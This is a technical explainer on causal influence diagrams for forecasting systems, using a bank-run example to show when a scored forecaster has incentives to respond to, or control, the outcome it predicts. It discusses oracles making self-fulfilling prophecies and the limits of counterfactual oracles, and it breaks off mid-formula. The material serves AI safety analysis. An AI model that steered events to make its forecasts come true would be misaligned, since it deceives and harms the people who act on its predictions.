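# When a forecasting system has an incentive to control the outcome it is scored on: analysis with causal influence diagrams

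## What is a causal influence diagram, and how does it represent a forecaster?

A forecasting system outputs a prediction, usually a probability, and receives a score once the outcome is known. Its designers choose the score to reward accuracy, which works well as long as the forecast does not affect the event. But when people read the forecast and act on it, the system can earn a good score either by predicting what would have happened anyway or by making a prediction that changes events to match it.

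A causal influence diagram is a graph with nodes for the facts of the case, the system's choice and its score, and arrows for cause and effect. An analyst can often work out from the arrows alone which facts a best-scoring system might use and which parts of the world it might gain by changing. The method applies to any forecaster, meaning any system that is scored on a prediction or answer it gives about the world. This includes question-answering systems and what the AI safety literature calls oracles.

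Suppose a newspaper runs a forecasting system that its readers trust, and the system announces that a certain bank will probably fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot pay them all, and it fails. The forecast was right and scores well, although the bank might have survived if the system had announced a lower probability of failure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a bank run of this kind as an example. It models the depositors' reaction as a smooth curve on which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be correct once published.

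The pattern is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was also a bank run, though a fictitious one, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology. A forecaster differs from a rumour because it is scored on whether its prediction comes true.

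The decision analysts Howard and Matheson invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s as a replacement for awkward manipulations of decision trees, according to their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005). Their original manuscript was a 1981 technical report that wasn't published in a journal until 2005, according to Horvitz's *From the Guest Editor* (2005). An analyst would draw what the client could choose, what was uncertain and what the client cared about, then use the drawing to help the client choose well.

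In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use influence diagrams for a different purpose. The decision-maker is a machine learning system. Its designers already know the objective, since they wrote it, and want to find out what behaviour it rewards. Causation matters more for this purpose. Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to have a causal meaning, which older influence diagrams did not in general do.

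### Nodes, arrows and the two forecasting diagrams

An ordinary variable is a fact about the world that the forecaster does not directly choose. A decision node represents what the system chooses, here the forecast. A utility node represents the number that the system's choices are supposed to maximize, here the score.

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can directly affect the second. Arrows into the decision node are called information links because they also specify what the system observes before it chooses. The forecaster does not observe a variable that lacks such a link, even if that variable strongly affects the outcome. A directed path follows the arrows from node to node, and no directed path may return to its starting node. Six variables are enough for most forecasting problems.

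| Symbol | Kind of node | Meaning | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | ordinary | causes of the outcome | the bank's financial health |
| E | ordinary, observed | evidence | the bank's accounts |
| F | decision | forecast | the announced probability of failure |
| A | ordinary | readers' action | 1 if depositors withdraw, 0 if they do not |
| Y | ordinary | outcome | 1 if the bank fails, 0 if it survives |
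| S | utility | score | a number that is higher when F is closer to Y |

The simpler of the two diagrams, the fixed-outcome diagram, leaves A out. Its arrows are C→E, C→Y, E→F, F→S and Y→S. The bank's health affects both its accounts and what happens to it, the forecaster sees the accounts and announces a number, and the score depends on that number and the outcome. No directed path runs from F to Y, so the forecast cannot affect the outcome. This diagram suits a weather forecast, or a bank forecast kept secret until the month is over. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) similarly draws ordinary supervised learning with no path from the system's answers to the correct labels, because the labels in the training data do not depend on those answers.

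Adding two arrows, F→A and A→Y, gives the published-forecast diagram. Depositors now read the forecast, and their actions affect whether the bank fails. The forecast therefore affects the score along two paths. The direct arrow F→S is there because a forecast closer to the outcome scores better. Along the path F→A→Y→S, the forecast changes the outcome it is scored against.

The same arrows also fit forecasts that defeat themselves, because they show that readers' actions affect the outcome but not in which direction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents those infections. A high forecast therefore prevents the infections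 it predicts, while a low one leads to many infections because no distancing is imposed, so no forecast is correct.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues propose that a correct diagram has a directed path from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could change the second. Including an arrow is therefore a weaker assumption than omitting one, because the effect may be tiny. Using the fixed-outcome diagram means assuming that nobody who could affect the bank will react to the forecast at all. Whether that is true depends on where the forecast goes as much as on how the system works inside, so the same software can fit this diagram when its forecasts are kept private but need the other diagram when they appear on a front page.

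Some of the diagram's detail is optional. Both 2019 papers use a coarser diagram for question-answering systems, in which the answer affects a single "world state" and the readers have no separate node. Merging A into Y in this way is fine if the analysis doesn't need to consider the readers separately. C is harder to leave out, even though the forecaster never sees it, because it is the reason the accounts and the failure are correlated. If C were simply deleted, the accounts would provide no evidence about the failure.

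### Functions, policies and interventions

A graph has no numbers in it. The 2019 formulation adds them by giving each ordinary variable a set of probabilities that depend on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses functions instead, which makes more precise questions possible. Each variable other than the decision is a function of its parents and its own random input, and the random inputs are independent of one another. All the chance in the model comes from these inputs, so their values and the forecaster's choice together determine every other variable.

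The bank example uses a weak bank, since strong banks usually survive a run, and the bank's accounts show that it is weak. Depositors withdraw their money if the forecast is at least 0.5 and otherwise leave it in the bank. The bank fails with probability 0.95 if they withdraw and 0.3 if they do not.

To write this with functions, let A be 1 when F is at least 0.5 and 0 when it is lower. Y depends on A and on a random whole number from 1 to 100. Without withdrawals, the bank fails if the number is 30 or less. With withdrawals, it fails if the number is 95 or less. So for 65 of the 100 numbers, those from 31 to 95, the bank fails if depositors run and survives if they don't.

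Because the random draw is the same whether or not the depositors run, we can ask whether this particular bank would have survived that day if the forecast had been lower. The two probabilities alone don't determine the answer, because they are also consistent with a separate random draw for each case, which would mean that some banks would survive a run but fail without one. The function is therefore an additional assumption that the modeller has to be able to defend.

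F has no function until a policy supplies one. A policy is a rule that assigns a forecast to each possible observation, and it may also use a random input. Once a policy is fixed, every variable has a definite probability distribution, and the score has an expected value, or average. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score, and several policies may be optimal. The analysis of incentives concerns optimal policies, so it applies to a real system only to the extent that training has produced a nearly optimal policy.

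An intervention is a change made from outside the model. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(A = 0) means replacing the function for A with the constant 0 and leaving every other function unchanged. A regulator who freezes all deposits carries out this intervention. The bank then fails with probability 0.3 whatever the newspaper prints, because the forecast can no longer affect what depositors do.

An onlooker who sees that nobody withdrew can infer that the forecast was below 0.5, and may learn something from this about the accounts and the bank's health. Under the regulator's freeze, the lack of withdrawals doesn't support this inference, because deposits would have stayed in the bank whatever the forecast was. An intervention can change only what is downstream of it.

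Everitt, Carey and colleagues also use soft interventions, which replace a variable's function with another function of the same parents. For example, a campaign might persuade depositors to stay calm until the forecast reaches 0.8. The depositors would still react to the forecast, but by a different rule.

### When one variable carries information about another

Forecasting relies on correlation as well as causation. In this model, a bank's accounts do not cause it to fail, but they help predict whether it will. A rule called d-separation lets us tell from the graph alone whether one variable can carry information about another, given what is already known. To apply it, we trace every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether each path is blocked. A path is blocked if it is blocked at any variable along it, which depends on how the arrows meet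 there.

- **Chain**, as in F→A→Y. The forecast carries information about the bank's failure by way of the depositors. For somebody who already knows whether they withdrew, this path has nothing more to offer, so knowing the middle variable blocks it.
- **Fork**, as in E←C→Y. Bad accounts and failure go together because poor health lies behind both. Knowing the middle variable blocks this path too: if the bank's true health were known exactly, the accounts would add nothing.
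- **Collider**, as in F→S←Y. Here the rule is reversed. The path is blocked to begin with, and knowing the middle variable, or anything downstream of it, opens it. Suppose somebody learns only that the squared error was 0.04. If they then hear that the forecast was 0.8, they can deduce that the bank failed, since survival would have meant an error of 0.64.

In the fixed-outcome diagram, two paths join the forecast and the outcome. The path through the score is blocked at the collider S. The other path, F←E←C→Y, is open, so forecasts and failures will be correlated, as they should be if the forecaster is any good, even though neither affects the other. Seeing the accounts blocks this path too, so the forecast gives someone who has seen them no further information about the bank.

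The published-forecast diagram has a third path, F→A→Y, which knowing the accounts does not block. Two banks with identical accounts can have different outcomes because they received different forecasts. Separating F from Y therefore requires knowing both E and A.

A graph can rule out a dependence between two variables, but it can only establish that one is possible. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues recall the standard results that two variables are independent whatever numbers the modeller fills in if the graph separates them, and dependent for at least some choice of numbers if it leaves them connected.

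### Scoring the forecast

The remaining piece is the function for S. A common choice is the squared error, also called the Brier score. For a forecast p and an outcome y that is either 1 or 0, it is

L(p, y) = (p − y)²

This is a loss, so smaller is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that both definitions of a score, as a reward and as a penalty, are in use, and most of the recent literature treats scores as penalties. Utility nodes hold something to maximise, so the diagram uses S = −L.

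Suppose the event has probability q. The loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, and the average rearranges to

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, and the second does not depend on p, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. For example, if the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.20 for a forecast of 1. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, or strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score is one of many others, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used in training large language models.

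Glenn Brier introduced the quadratic score in 1950, looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general idea in 1956. As Boeken and colleagues point out, one of his stated assumptions was that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

The argument for honest reporting depends on that assumption because it treats q as a constant. In the fixed-outcome diagram, q is constant given the evidence, so the forecaster's choice of p cannot change the term q(1 − q). In the published-forecast diagram, q is the probability of the outcome under the intervention do(F = p), so it can change with p. For the weak bank, q is 0.3 after any forecast below one half and 0.95 after any forecast of one half or above. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.95 would both be accurate, but 0.95 has the lower expected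 loss.

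## Which facts does an optimal forecast respond to?

A forecaster may receive far more information than it needs. If the newspaper's system receives both the bank's accounts and last night's football results, the best policy will use the accounts and can ignore the football. Its forecast will also respond to some facts the system doesn't observe, such as the bank's health, because a bank in worse health files worse accounts. To find which facts matter, we therefore identify the useful observations and then follow the diagram's arrows back to their causes.

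### What an observation is worth

An observation is material if deleting its arrow into F would lower the highest expected score that any policy can reach. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, uses the term for observations that affect a choice and thereby improve it. The size of the drop is the observation's value of information. If V* is the expected score of an optimal policy, then

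value of information of X = V*(with X→F) − V*(without X→F)

The optimal policy may differ between the two versions of the diagram.

The definition also covers variables that the forecaster does not observe, since we can add the missing arrow from the variable to F and see how much the best score improves. Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that the definition can't cover anything downstream of F, because the new arrow would complete a cycle. The forecaster would have to observe an effect of its forecast before choosing the forecast.

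Suppose the newspaper keeps its forecasts secret. Half of all banks are weak and fail with probability 0.3, the rest are strong and fail with probability 0.1, and the accounts show whether a bank is weak or strong. With the accounts, the best policy forecasts 0.3 or 0.1 and has an expected squared error of 0.15, the average of 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.1 × 0.9. Without the accounts, the best policy always forecasts 0.2 and has an expected squared error of 0.16. The value of the accounts is the difference, 0.01. When the forecast can't affect the outcome and the score is squared error, the value of an observation is always the average squared change it makes to the forecast, which here is 0.1².

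### Testing an observation on the graph

Often the arrows alone show that an observation is worthless. An observation X is nonrequisite if d-separation holds between X and the score, given the forecast and everything else the forecaster observes:

X ⊥ S | F and the observations other than X

Otherwise X is requisite. The general rule refers to all the utility nodes downstream of the decision, because the decision can't affect any others. A forecaster has only one utility node, S, which is always downstream because of the arrow F→S.

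The test works because, if X is separated from S given the forecast p and the other observations, the expected score from announcing p doesn't depend on X once those observations are fixed. This is true for every p, so the best p doesn't depend on X either, and the forecaster loses nothing by ignoring X.

The bank's accounts (E) are requisite in both basic diagrams. The path E→F→S is blocked because the test holds F fixed, but E←C→Y→S is open because the forecaster observes neither the bank's health (C) nor its fate (Y). The extra arrows in the published-forecast diagram don't close this path.

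Everitt and colleagues (2019) give an example of an observation that fails the test. A system recommends how many calories a person should eat, using a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance. The estimate is calculated only from the step count, so it adds no information about the person's physical activity. It is therefore nonrequisite, even though it is strongly correlated with that activity.

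The test can also pick out an observation that looks irrelevant. Suppose some auditors are lenient, and the forecaster sees the auditor's name as well as the accounts. The auditor doesn't affect the bank's health or whether it fails, but good accounts are weaker evidence of its health when a lenient auditor has signed them. In the graph, arrows from the auditor and the bank's health meet at the accounts, which makes the accounts a collider. Observing them opens the path between the auditor and the bank's health. The auditor's name is therefore requisite, though it would be useless to a forecaster that couldn't see the accounts.

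The test is sound, meaning that a nonrequisite observation has no value whatever numbers the modeller fills in. It is also complete, meaning that every requisite observation has value for at least one choice of numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) proves completeness for diagrams with a single decision. The proof needs more than the standard result that variables can be dependent when they are not d-separated, because a variable might carry information about the score without changing which forecast is best. For example, it might show only that every forecast will do badly in this case.

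The proof therefore constructs a suitable model for each graph. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the simplest one, in which X is a fair coin and the decision earns 1 if it matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. Observing the coin raises the best expected score from 0.5 to 1. If the path from X to the score runs through colliders, as with the auditor, the construction resembles encryption, with X as the key that unscrambles a bit contained in the other observations.

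These constructions can use any scoring function, including ones unsuitable for rewarding forecasts. This doesn't matter for the accounts, because the bank example already shows that they are worth 0.01 under squared error.

An observation can be requisite without being material in a particular model. Suppose the bank files identical accounts with two regulators and the forecaster sees both copies. Neither copy improves the forecast once the forecaster has the other. But the graph only has an arrow from the bank's health to each copy and doesn't show that the copies are identical, so both count as requisite. Counting both is cautious, because deleting the links from both copies to the forecast would lower the forecaster's score by the full 0.01.

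### From observations to their causes

Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations leaves a smaller graph called the minimal reduction. At least one optimal policy uses only the observations whose links remain.

A forecaster that publishes every week makes many decisions, so the analyst has to delete nonrequisite links one at a time, because deleting one can make another nonrequisite. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that the repeated test is complete for observations of ordinary variables if the graph is "soluble", which roughly means that the system retains whatever earlier information still bears on its later choices. Carey describes the search for a complete test for other graphs as still open in 2024.

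A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the forecast for at least one setting of the model's random inputs. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The forecaster does not have to observe X directly.

*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) states explicitly that the policy stays fixed during the intervention. If a dishonest official doctored a strong bank's accounts to make it look weak, the forecast would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, although the bank's prospects hadn't changed. A forecaster trained where doctoring was common might use a different policy, but that policy would be optimal for a different model.

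A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to F. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) states the same condition without the reduced graph: X must be a requisite observation or be able to affect one.

One half of the proof shows that X has no response incentive if the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to F. Without such a path, no intervention on X can affect any of the requisite observations, so an optimal policy that uses only those observations gives the same forecast whatever happens to X. Since this optimal policy doesn't respond to X, X has no response incentive. Other optimal policies might still respond, for example by using the football results to choose between two forecasts with equal expected scores, but responding doesn't improve their expected score.

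For the other half, the proof chooses numbers so that useful information travels down the path from X and every optimal policy must use it. As with materiality, this shows that a response incentive is possible given the arrows. It does not show whether a particular bank and forecaster have one. Carey adds that the criteria concern whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is. An observation is material even if it improves the expected score by only a millionth.

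The minimal reduction removes no links from either basic diagram, because the accounts are the only observation and they are requisite. The path C→E→F therefore remains, and both diagrams admit a response incentive on the bank's health. In the example with secret forecasts, an intervention that turned a weak bank into a strong one would improve its accounts and lower the forecast from 0.3 to 0.1. Every optimal policy responds this way, because under squared error each set of accounts has only one best forecast.

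The outcome Y has no response incentive in either diagram. In the published-forecast diagram, Y and the depositors' action A are both downstream of F, so a directed path from either one back to F would create a cycle. In the fixed-outcome diagram, Y isn't downstream of F, but its only arrow leads to the score. If the government unexpectedly rescues a failing bank after the forecast is published, the forecast does not change.

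### Wanting to know something and being able to respond to it

Value of information and response incentives often go together, but either can occur alone. The outcome in the fixed-outcome diagram has value of information but no response incentive. A forecaster that could see in advance whether the bank would fail would announce 0 or 1, which for the secret forecasts above would eliminate the remaining expected error of 0.15. But no arrow connects the outcome to anything the forecaster sees. Carey and colleagues give the similar case of a pilot who would fly better knowing the altitude but can't respond to it because the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

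Conversely, a fact can have a response incentive but no value of information. This happens when the forecaster observes an interest rate that affects whether banks fail, and a committee vote alone determines that rate. The vote has a response incentive because a different vote would change the rate and therefore the forecast. But learning the vote would not help the forecaster, because the vote affects banks only through the rate, which the forecaster already knows. The same pattern appears in Carey's thesis, in a system that predicts students' grades. There, race can have a response incentive through the applicant's high school but no value of information.

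Value of information concerns what a forecaster would gain from seeing a variable in addition to its existing observations, while a response incentive concerns the influence the variable already has on the forecast through those observations. Showing that a forecaster would gain nothing from being told a sensitive fact therefore doesn't show that its forecast is independent of that fact.

### Does the forecast depend on how far readers trust it?

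Readers who trust the newspaper are more likely to act on its forecasts. Let T be how much they trust it, and let R be a reader survey that measures T. The forecaster sees R along with the accounts. Whether an optimal forecaster should use the survey depends on whether readers can affect the bank.

In the fixed-outcome case, the arrows T→A and F→A let readers react to the forecast, but no arrow runs from A to Y, perhaps because the readers live abroad and have no money in the bank. To test whether R is requisite, we can use the tracing procedure from Everitt and colleagues (2019), which starts at the score S and works backwards. From S we can go back to F, where the route stops because the test holds F fixed, or to Y and then C. From C we can go forward to the accounts. Because the forecaster observes the accounts, the route could continue only to another of their causes, but they have no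 cause other than C. No route reaches the survey, so R is nonrequisite, the minimal reduction drops the link R→F, and T has no response incentive.

This conclusion also depends on the absence of an arrow from C to T. If bad banking news made people trust the newspaper more, the bank's health would affect T, and the survey would be indirect evidence about the bank. The path R←T←C→Y→S would then be open, and R would be requisite even though readers had no influence on the outcome.

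This result can be used to check the model. With squared error and a fixed outcome, each set of accounts has only one best forecast. So if a secret forecaster changes its answer when someone changes the survey figures but not the accounts, either the diagram is missing an arrow or the forecaster isn't following an optimal policy for the diagram.

If the readers have money in the bank, we add the arrow A→Y, which produces the published-forecast diagram. The survey R is now connected to S by the path R←T→A→Y→S. This path is open because the forecaster observes none of the three variables in the middle and none of them is a collider on it. R is therefore now requisite, so the path T→R→F stays in the minimal reduction and the diagram admits a response incentive on trust.

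Suppose that trusting depositors react to the newspaper's forecast for the weak bank as before, so that any forecast of at least 0.5 raises the bank's probability of failure from 0.3 to 0.95. Distrustful depositors ignore the newspaper, so the probability stays at 0.3. The expected squared errors are as follows.

| Forecast for the weak bank | Readers trust the newspaper | Readers distrust it |
|---|---|---|
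| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.6325 |

If the survey measures trust perfectly, the optimal forecast is 0.95 for trusting readers and 0.3 for distrustful ones, even though the accounts are identical in both cases. When the two kinds of reader are equally likely, the expected error with the survey is about 0.129. Without the survey, the forecaster does best by announcing 0.3 every time, which gives an expected error of 0.21. The survey therefore reduces expected error by about 0.081, roughly eight times the reduction that the accounts gave the forecaster whose forecasts stayed secret.

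Removing the survey would stop the forecast from responding to trust. In this example it would also prevent the run, but only because readers trust the newspaper in no more than half the cases. If they trusted it more than about 62 per cent of the time, a forecaster without the survey would score best by announcing a probability of at least 0.7 for every weak bank, and the trusting depositors would withdraw.

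## When does a forecaster have an incentive to control the outcome it is scored on?

Any forecaster would score better if it could choose the outcome as well as the forecast. For example, a weather service that could make it rain could ensure that its rain forecasts were correct. But this possible gain gives the service a reason to choose one forecast over another only if its forecasts can affect the weather. The first graphical definition of these incentives, published in 2019, covered only what a system would gain from setting a variable. Later papers also covered whether the system could set it.

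### The intervention incentive

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues analysed a question-answering system whose only goal is to answer correctly. The system's reward depends on the query, the answer and a world state that the answer affects. If someone asks for the price of a stock one week ahead, traders who learn the answer will take it into account, which may make an otherwise correct answer wrong. Conversely, a respected system could cause a company's bankruptcy by predicting it, as in the bank run.

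Everitt and colleagues say there is an "intervention incentive" on a variable if a system that chooses its answer could earn a higher expected reward by also choosing how that variable behaves. The world state meets this condition, so they concluded that the system has an incentive to influence the world, for example with a self-fulfilling prophecy. They called this unfortunate because people had favoured question-answering systems partly for their limited influence on the world.

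The conclusion is reasonable for this diagram because an arrow runs from the answer to the world state, but the definition of an intervention incentive doesn't depend on that arrow. Without it, the system would still answer more accurately if it could set the world state, so the incentive would remain. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual oracles, which earn rewards only for answers that nobody reads, still have this incentive but no way to act on it.

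Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that the definition of an intervention incentive includes events a system can't feasibly bring about. For example, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause it.

The 2019 paper partly anticipated this. It explains that an intervention incentive on a variable downstream of the decision suggests an instrumental goal, but that a system can't influence a variable that isn't downstream, just as we can't change the strength of gravity. It avoids the name "control incentive", arguing that the term should apply only to variables the system can influence. Later papers built this distinction into their definitions. They returned to an older name, value of control, for what the 2019 paper called an intervention incentive, and defined a separate instrumental control incentive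 for variables that the system can both influence and gain from influencing.

### What control of a variable would be worth

Let g be a new rule for determining X from its existing parents and its own random input. The value of control of X is the most that the forecaster could gain if it were allowed to choose g:

value of control of X = (best expected score when choosing both a policy and g) − (best expected score when choosing only a policy)

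X has value of control if this difference is positive. In a 2010 paper quoted by Everitt and colleagues, the decision analysts Shachter and Heckerman describe the value of control as the most that somebody should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable.

The newspaper that keeps its forecasts secret has an expected squared error of 0.15 under its best policy. If it could control the outcome Y, it could reduce this error to 0 by making every bank survive and always forecasting 0. It could do equally well by making every bank fail and always forecasting 1, because squared error depends only on how close the forecast is to the outcome, not on whether the outcome is good.

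Controlling the banks' health, C, would be worth 0.06, because the expected error would fall from 0.15 to 0.09 if every bank were strong. Controlling the accounts, E, would be worth nothing, because they are already as informative as they can be. If they were uninformative, being able to make them accurate would be worth 0.01.

The 2019 paper distinguishes these two kinds of benefit by whether the path to the score passes through the decision. Controlling Y affects the score directly, while controlling the accounts helps only by giving the forecaster better information. The definition lets the forecaster choose a rule for X instead of a single fixed value because, if every bank had to file the same accounts, the forecaster could only lose information.

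### The graphical test for value of control

A diagram admits value of control for a variable X exactly when its minimal reduction (the diagram without its nonrequisite information links) contains a directed path from X to the score S. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, says the only earlier test was Shachter's from 1986, which ruled out value of control only if X had no directed path to S in the full diagram.

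The two tests give different results for the reader survey when the readers live abroad and can't affect the bank. The full diagram contains the path R→F→S, so Shachter's test can't rule out value of control for the survey. But the survey is nonrequisite in this case, so the minimal reduction lacks the arrow R→F, and the newer test rules out value of control. The forecaster can do its best while ignoring the survey, so it gains nothing by changing it.

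To see why the test is sound, suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to S, and we replace X's rule with any new rule g. The graph stays the same, so the same observations are nonrequisite, and some optimal policy for the changed model uses only the requisite ones. Under this policy, X can't affect the score, because it could do so only along a directed path in the minimal reduction. So if we restore X's original rule and keep the policy, the expected score doesn't change. The forecaster could have achieved this score without controlling X, so controlling X has no value.

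The proof that the test is also complete constructs a model for each kind of path. If the path avoids F, the model sets X to 0 by default and makes every later variable on the path copy the one before it, so changing X to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. If the path passes through F, the proof reuses the construction for response incentives, with X as a switch for the observation. While X is 0, the observation is blank and the system's expected score is at most 0. Setting X to 1 restores the information, so the system can score 1.

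### The instrumental control incentive

The second definition also concerns means. Suppose the newspaper announces its forecast under an optimal policy, and let d be some other forecast. Let X_d be the value X would have had if the newspaper had announced d. We keep the actual forecast but set X to X_d, and write the resulting score as S(X_d). This score is a nested counterfactual because it takes the value X would have had under d and uses it in a case where the newspaper announced a different forecast.

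In *Agent Incentives*, X has an instrumental control incentive, given the evidence e, if every optimal policy satisfies

𝔼[S(X_d) | E = e] ≠ 𝔼[S | E = e]

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value. The two sides differ only if the forecast affects X and X in turn affects the score.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues explain the idea by imagining two copies of the system's decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. If the choice of the first copy affects the score, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X.

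In the bank example, the newspaper could print one copy of the forecast for depositors and send the other to the scorer in a sealed envelope. The forecast affects the score only through the depositors and through the scorer's comparison, so these two copies account for all of its effects. The outcome has an instrumental control incentive if changing the printed forecast, while keeping the optimal one in the envelope, changes the expected score.

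In Judea Pearl's terminology, the difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect, the part of the forecast's effect on the score that goes through X. This excludes side effects. For example, forecasts of bank failures may sell more newspapers, but if sales don't affect the score, the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive on sales, even if the best forecasts reliably increase them.

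### Which alternative forecast counts?

The formula in *Agent Incentives* does not specify whether the inequality must hold for every alternative d or only for some d. Carey repeats the formula in his 2024 thesis without clarifying this.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive can't require the two sides to differ for every d. At least one optimal policy always announces a single forecast for each set of evidence. If d is that forecast, X_d is X and the two sides are equal. Under that reading, no variable could have an instrumental control incentive in any model, and the theorem about which graphs admit one would be false.

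The 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues, which uses the shorter name "control incentive", states explicitly that for every optimal policy, there must be some evidence that can occur and some alternative d for which the two sides differ. The proofs in *Agent Incentives* and in the thesis fit this reading, since each uses a single value, d = 0, to show that the incentive exists. The definition should therefore read "for every optimal policy, there is some d".

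The order of these words matters when several forecasts are equally good. Suppose a bank is certain to fail after any forecast of at least 0.5 and certain to survive after any lower one, so forecasts of 0 and 1 are both perfect. If the policy announces 0, d = 1 shows the incentive, because the bank fails and the error rises from 0 to 1. If the policy announces 1, a d below 0.5 is needed instead. No single d works for both policies, although the forecast affects the score through the bank in both cases.

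The 2020 version also lets the evidence differ between policies, while the 2021 version fixes it in advance. For a single forecast, this difference doesn't affect whether the incentive exists, because one optimal policy can always combine the best forecasts for different sets of accounts.

### The graphical test for the instrumental control incentive

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the forecast to the score that passes through X:

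F → … → X → … → S

Nonrequisite links don't need to be deleted first, because they can't be part of the path. They are information links, which point into F, and a path that starts at F can't return to it without creating a cycle.

Soundness holds because, if there is no such path, either F has no directed path to X or X has no directed path to S. If F can't affect X, then X_d equals X for every setting of the random inputs, so inserting X_d leaves the score unchanged. If X can't affect S, then inserting any value of X leaves the score unchanged. In both cases the two scores are equal for every setting of the random inputs, so their expected values are equal.

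This argument doesn't depend on the policy being optimal. If the forecast really has no path to the bank, even a badly trained forecaster can't change its score by changing what happens to the bank. The proof for value of control, however, relies on an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations.

To prove completeness, take any path of the required form and let each variable on it copy its predecessor, with every other variable fixed at 0. The system chooses 0 or 1, and its score equals its choice, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X is then set to 0, the value it would have had under d = 0, every variable after it on the path also becomes 0, and the score falls from 1 to 0.

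Applied to the path F→A→Y→S, this construction would give the forecaster a score of 1 whenever the bank failed, regardless of the forecast, and nobody would score forecasts that way. The theorem therefore shows only that some utility function produces the incentive in the published-forecast diagram. Determining whether squared error does requires a model with numbers.

### The two forecasting diagrams

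The minimal reduction removes nothing from either basic diagram, so we can read both tests directly from the arrows.

| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| C, the bank's health | admitted in both diagrams | ruled out in both |
| E, the accounts | admitted in both diagrams | ruled out in both |
| A, the depositors' action | admitted in the published-forecast diagram | admitted in the published-forecast diagram |
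| Y, whether the bank fails | admitted in both diagrams | admitted only in the published-forecast diagram |
| S, the score | admitted in both diagrams | admitted in both |

The score appears in every column because the forecast always affects it directly. This effect is harmless, since a forecaster with no influence over its own score would have no reason to be accurate.

An arrow from the outcome into the score is enough to give the outcome value of control, even when the forecaster can't affect it. An instrumental control incentive is possible only with the added path F→A→Y. The forecaster might gain from changing the bank's health but can't, because the bank's health is upstream of the forecast in both diagrams.

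### The bank calculation

For the weak bank with trusting depositors, the optimal forecast is 0.95, with an expected squared error of 0.0475. A forecast of 0.3, which doesn't trigger withdrawals, has an expected squared error of 0.21.

To test for the incentive, we keep 0.95 as the forecast to be scored but let the depositors react as if the newspaper had announced 0.3. The bank now fails with probability 0.3, so the expected error is

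0.3 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.7 × 0.95² = 0.6325

This differs from 0.0475, and 0.95 is the only optimal forecast, so there is an instrumental control incentive on Y. There is also one on A, because the forecast affects the bank only through the depositors. The table shows the expected error for each combination of the scored forecast and the one that depositors see.

| | Depositors see 0.3 | Depositors see 0.95 |
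|---|---|---|
| Scorer receives 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Scorer receives 0.95 | 0.6325 | 0.0475 |

The table lets us split the benefit of announcing 0.95 instead of 0.3 into two steps. Changing only the scorer's copy raises the error from 0.21 to 0.6325, because 0.95 is a bad forecast for a bank that will probably survive. Changing the depositors' copy as well lowers the error to 0.0475. Overall, the error falls by 0.1625, entirely because of the announcement's effect on the bank.

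The difference between the two expected scores, 0.6325 and 0.0475, is 0.585. This is therefore much larger than the forecaster's net gain from causing the run, because the test doesn't let the forecaster change its scored forecast to suit the calmer depositors. The definition requires only that the two expected scores differ, by any amount and in either direction. Whether an optimal forecaster with this incentive would steer events is a separate question.

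These four numbers depend only on the two probabilities of failure, 0.95 with withdrawals and 0.3 without. They don't require the more debatable assumption that one random draw determines both whether a bank would fail with a run and whether the same bank would fail without one.

### When a model lacks an incentive that its diagram admits

A simple formula covers every reaction to a published forecast. Let the reaction function f(p) be the probability that the event happens if the newspaper announces p. The squared error of a forecast p is greater by 1 − 2p if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the scored forecast stays at p while the world reacts to d, the expected error therefore changes by

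(1 − 2p) × (f(d) − f(p))

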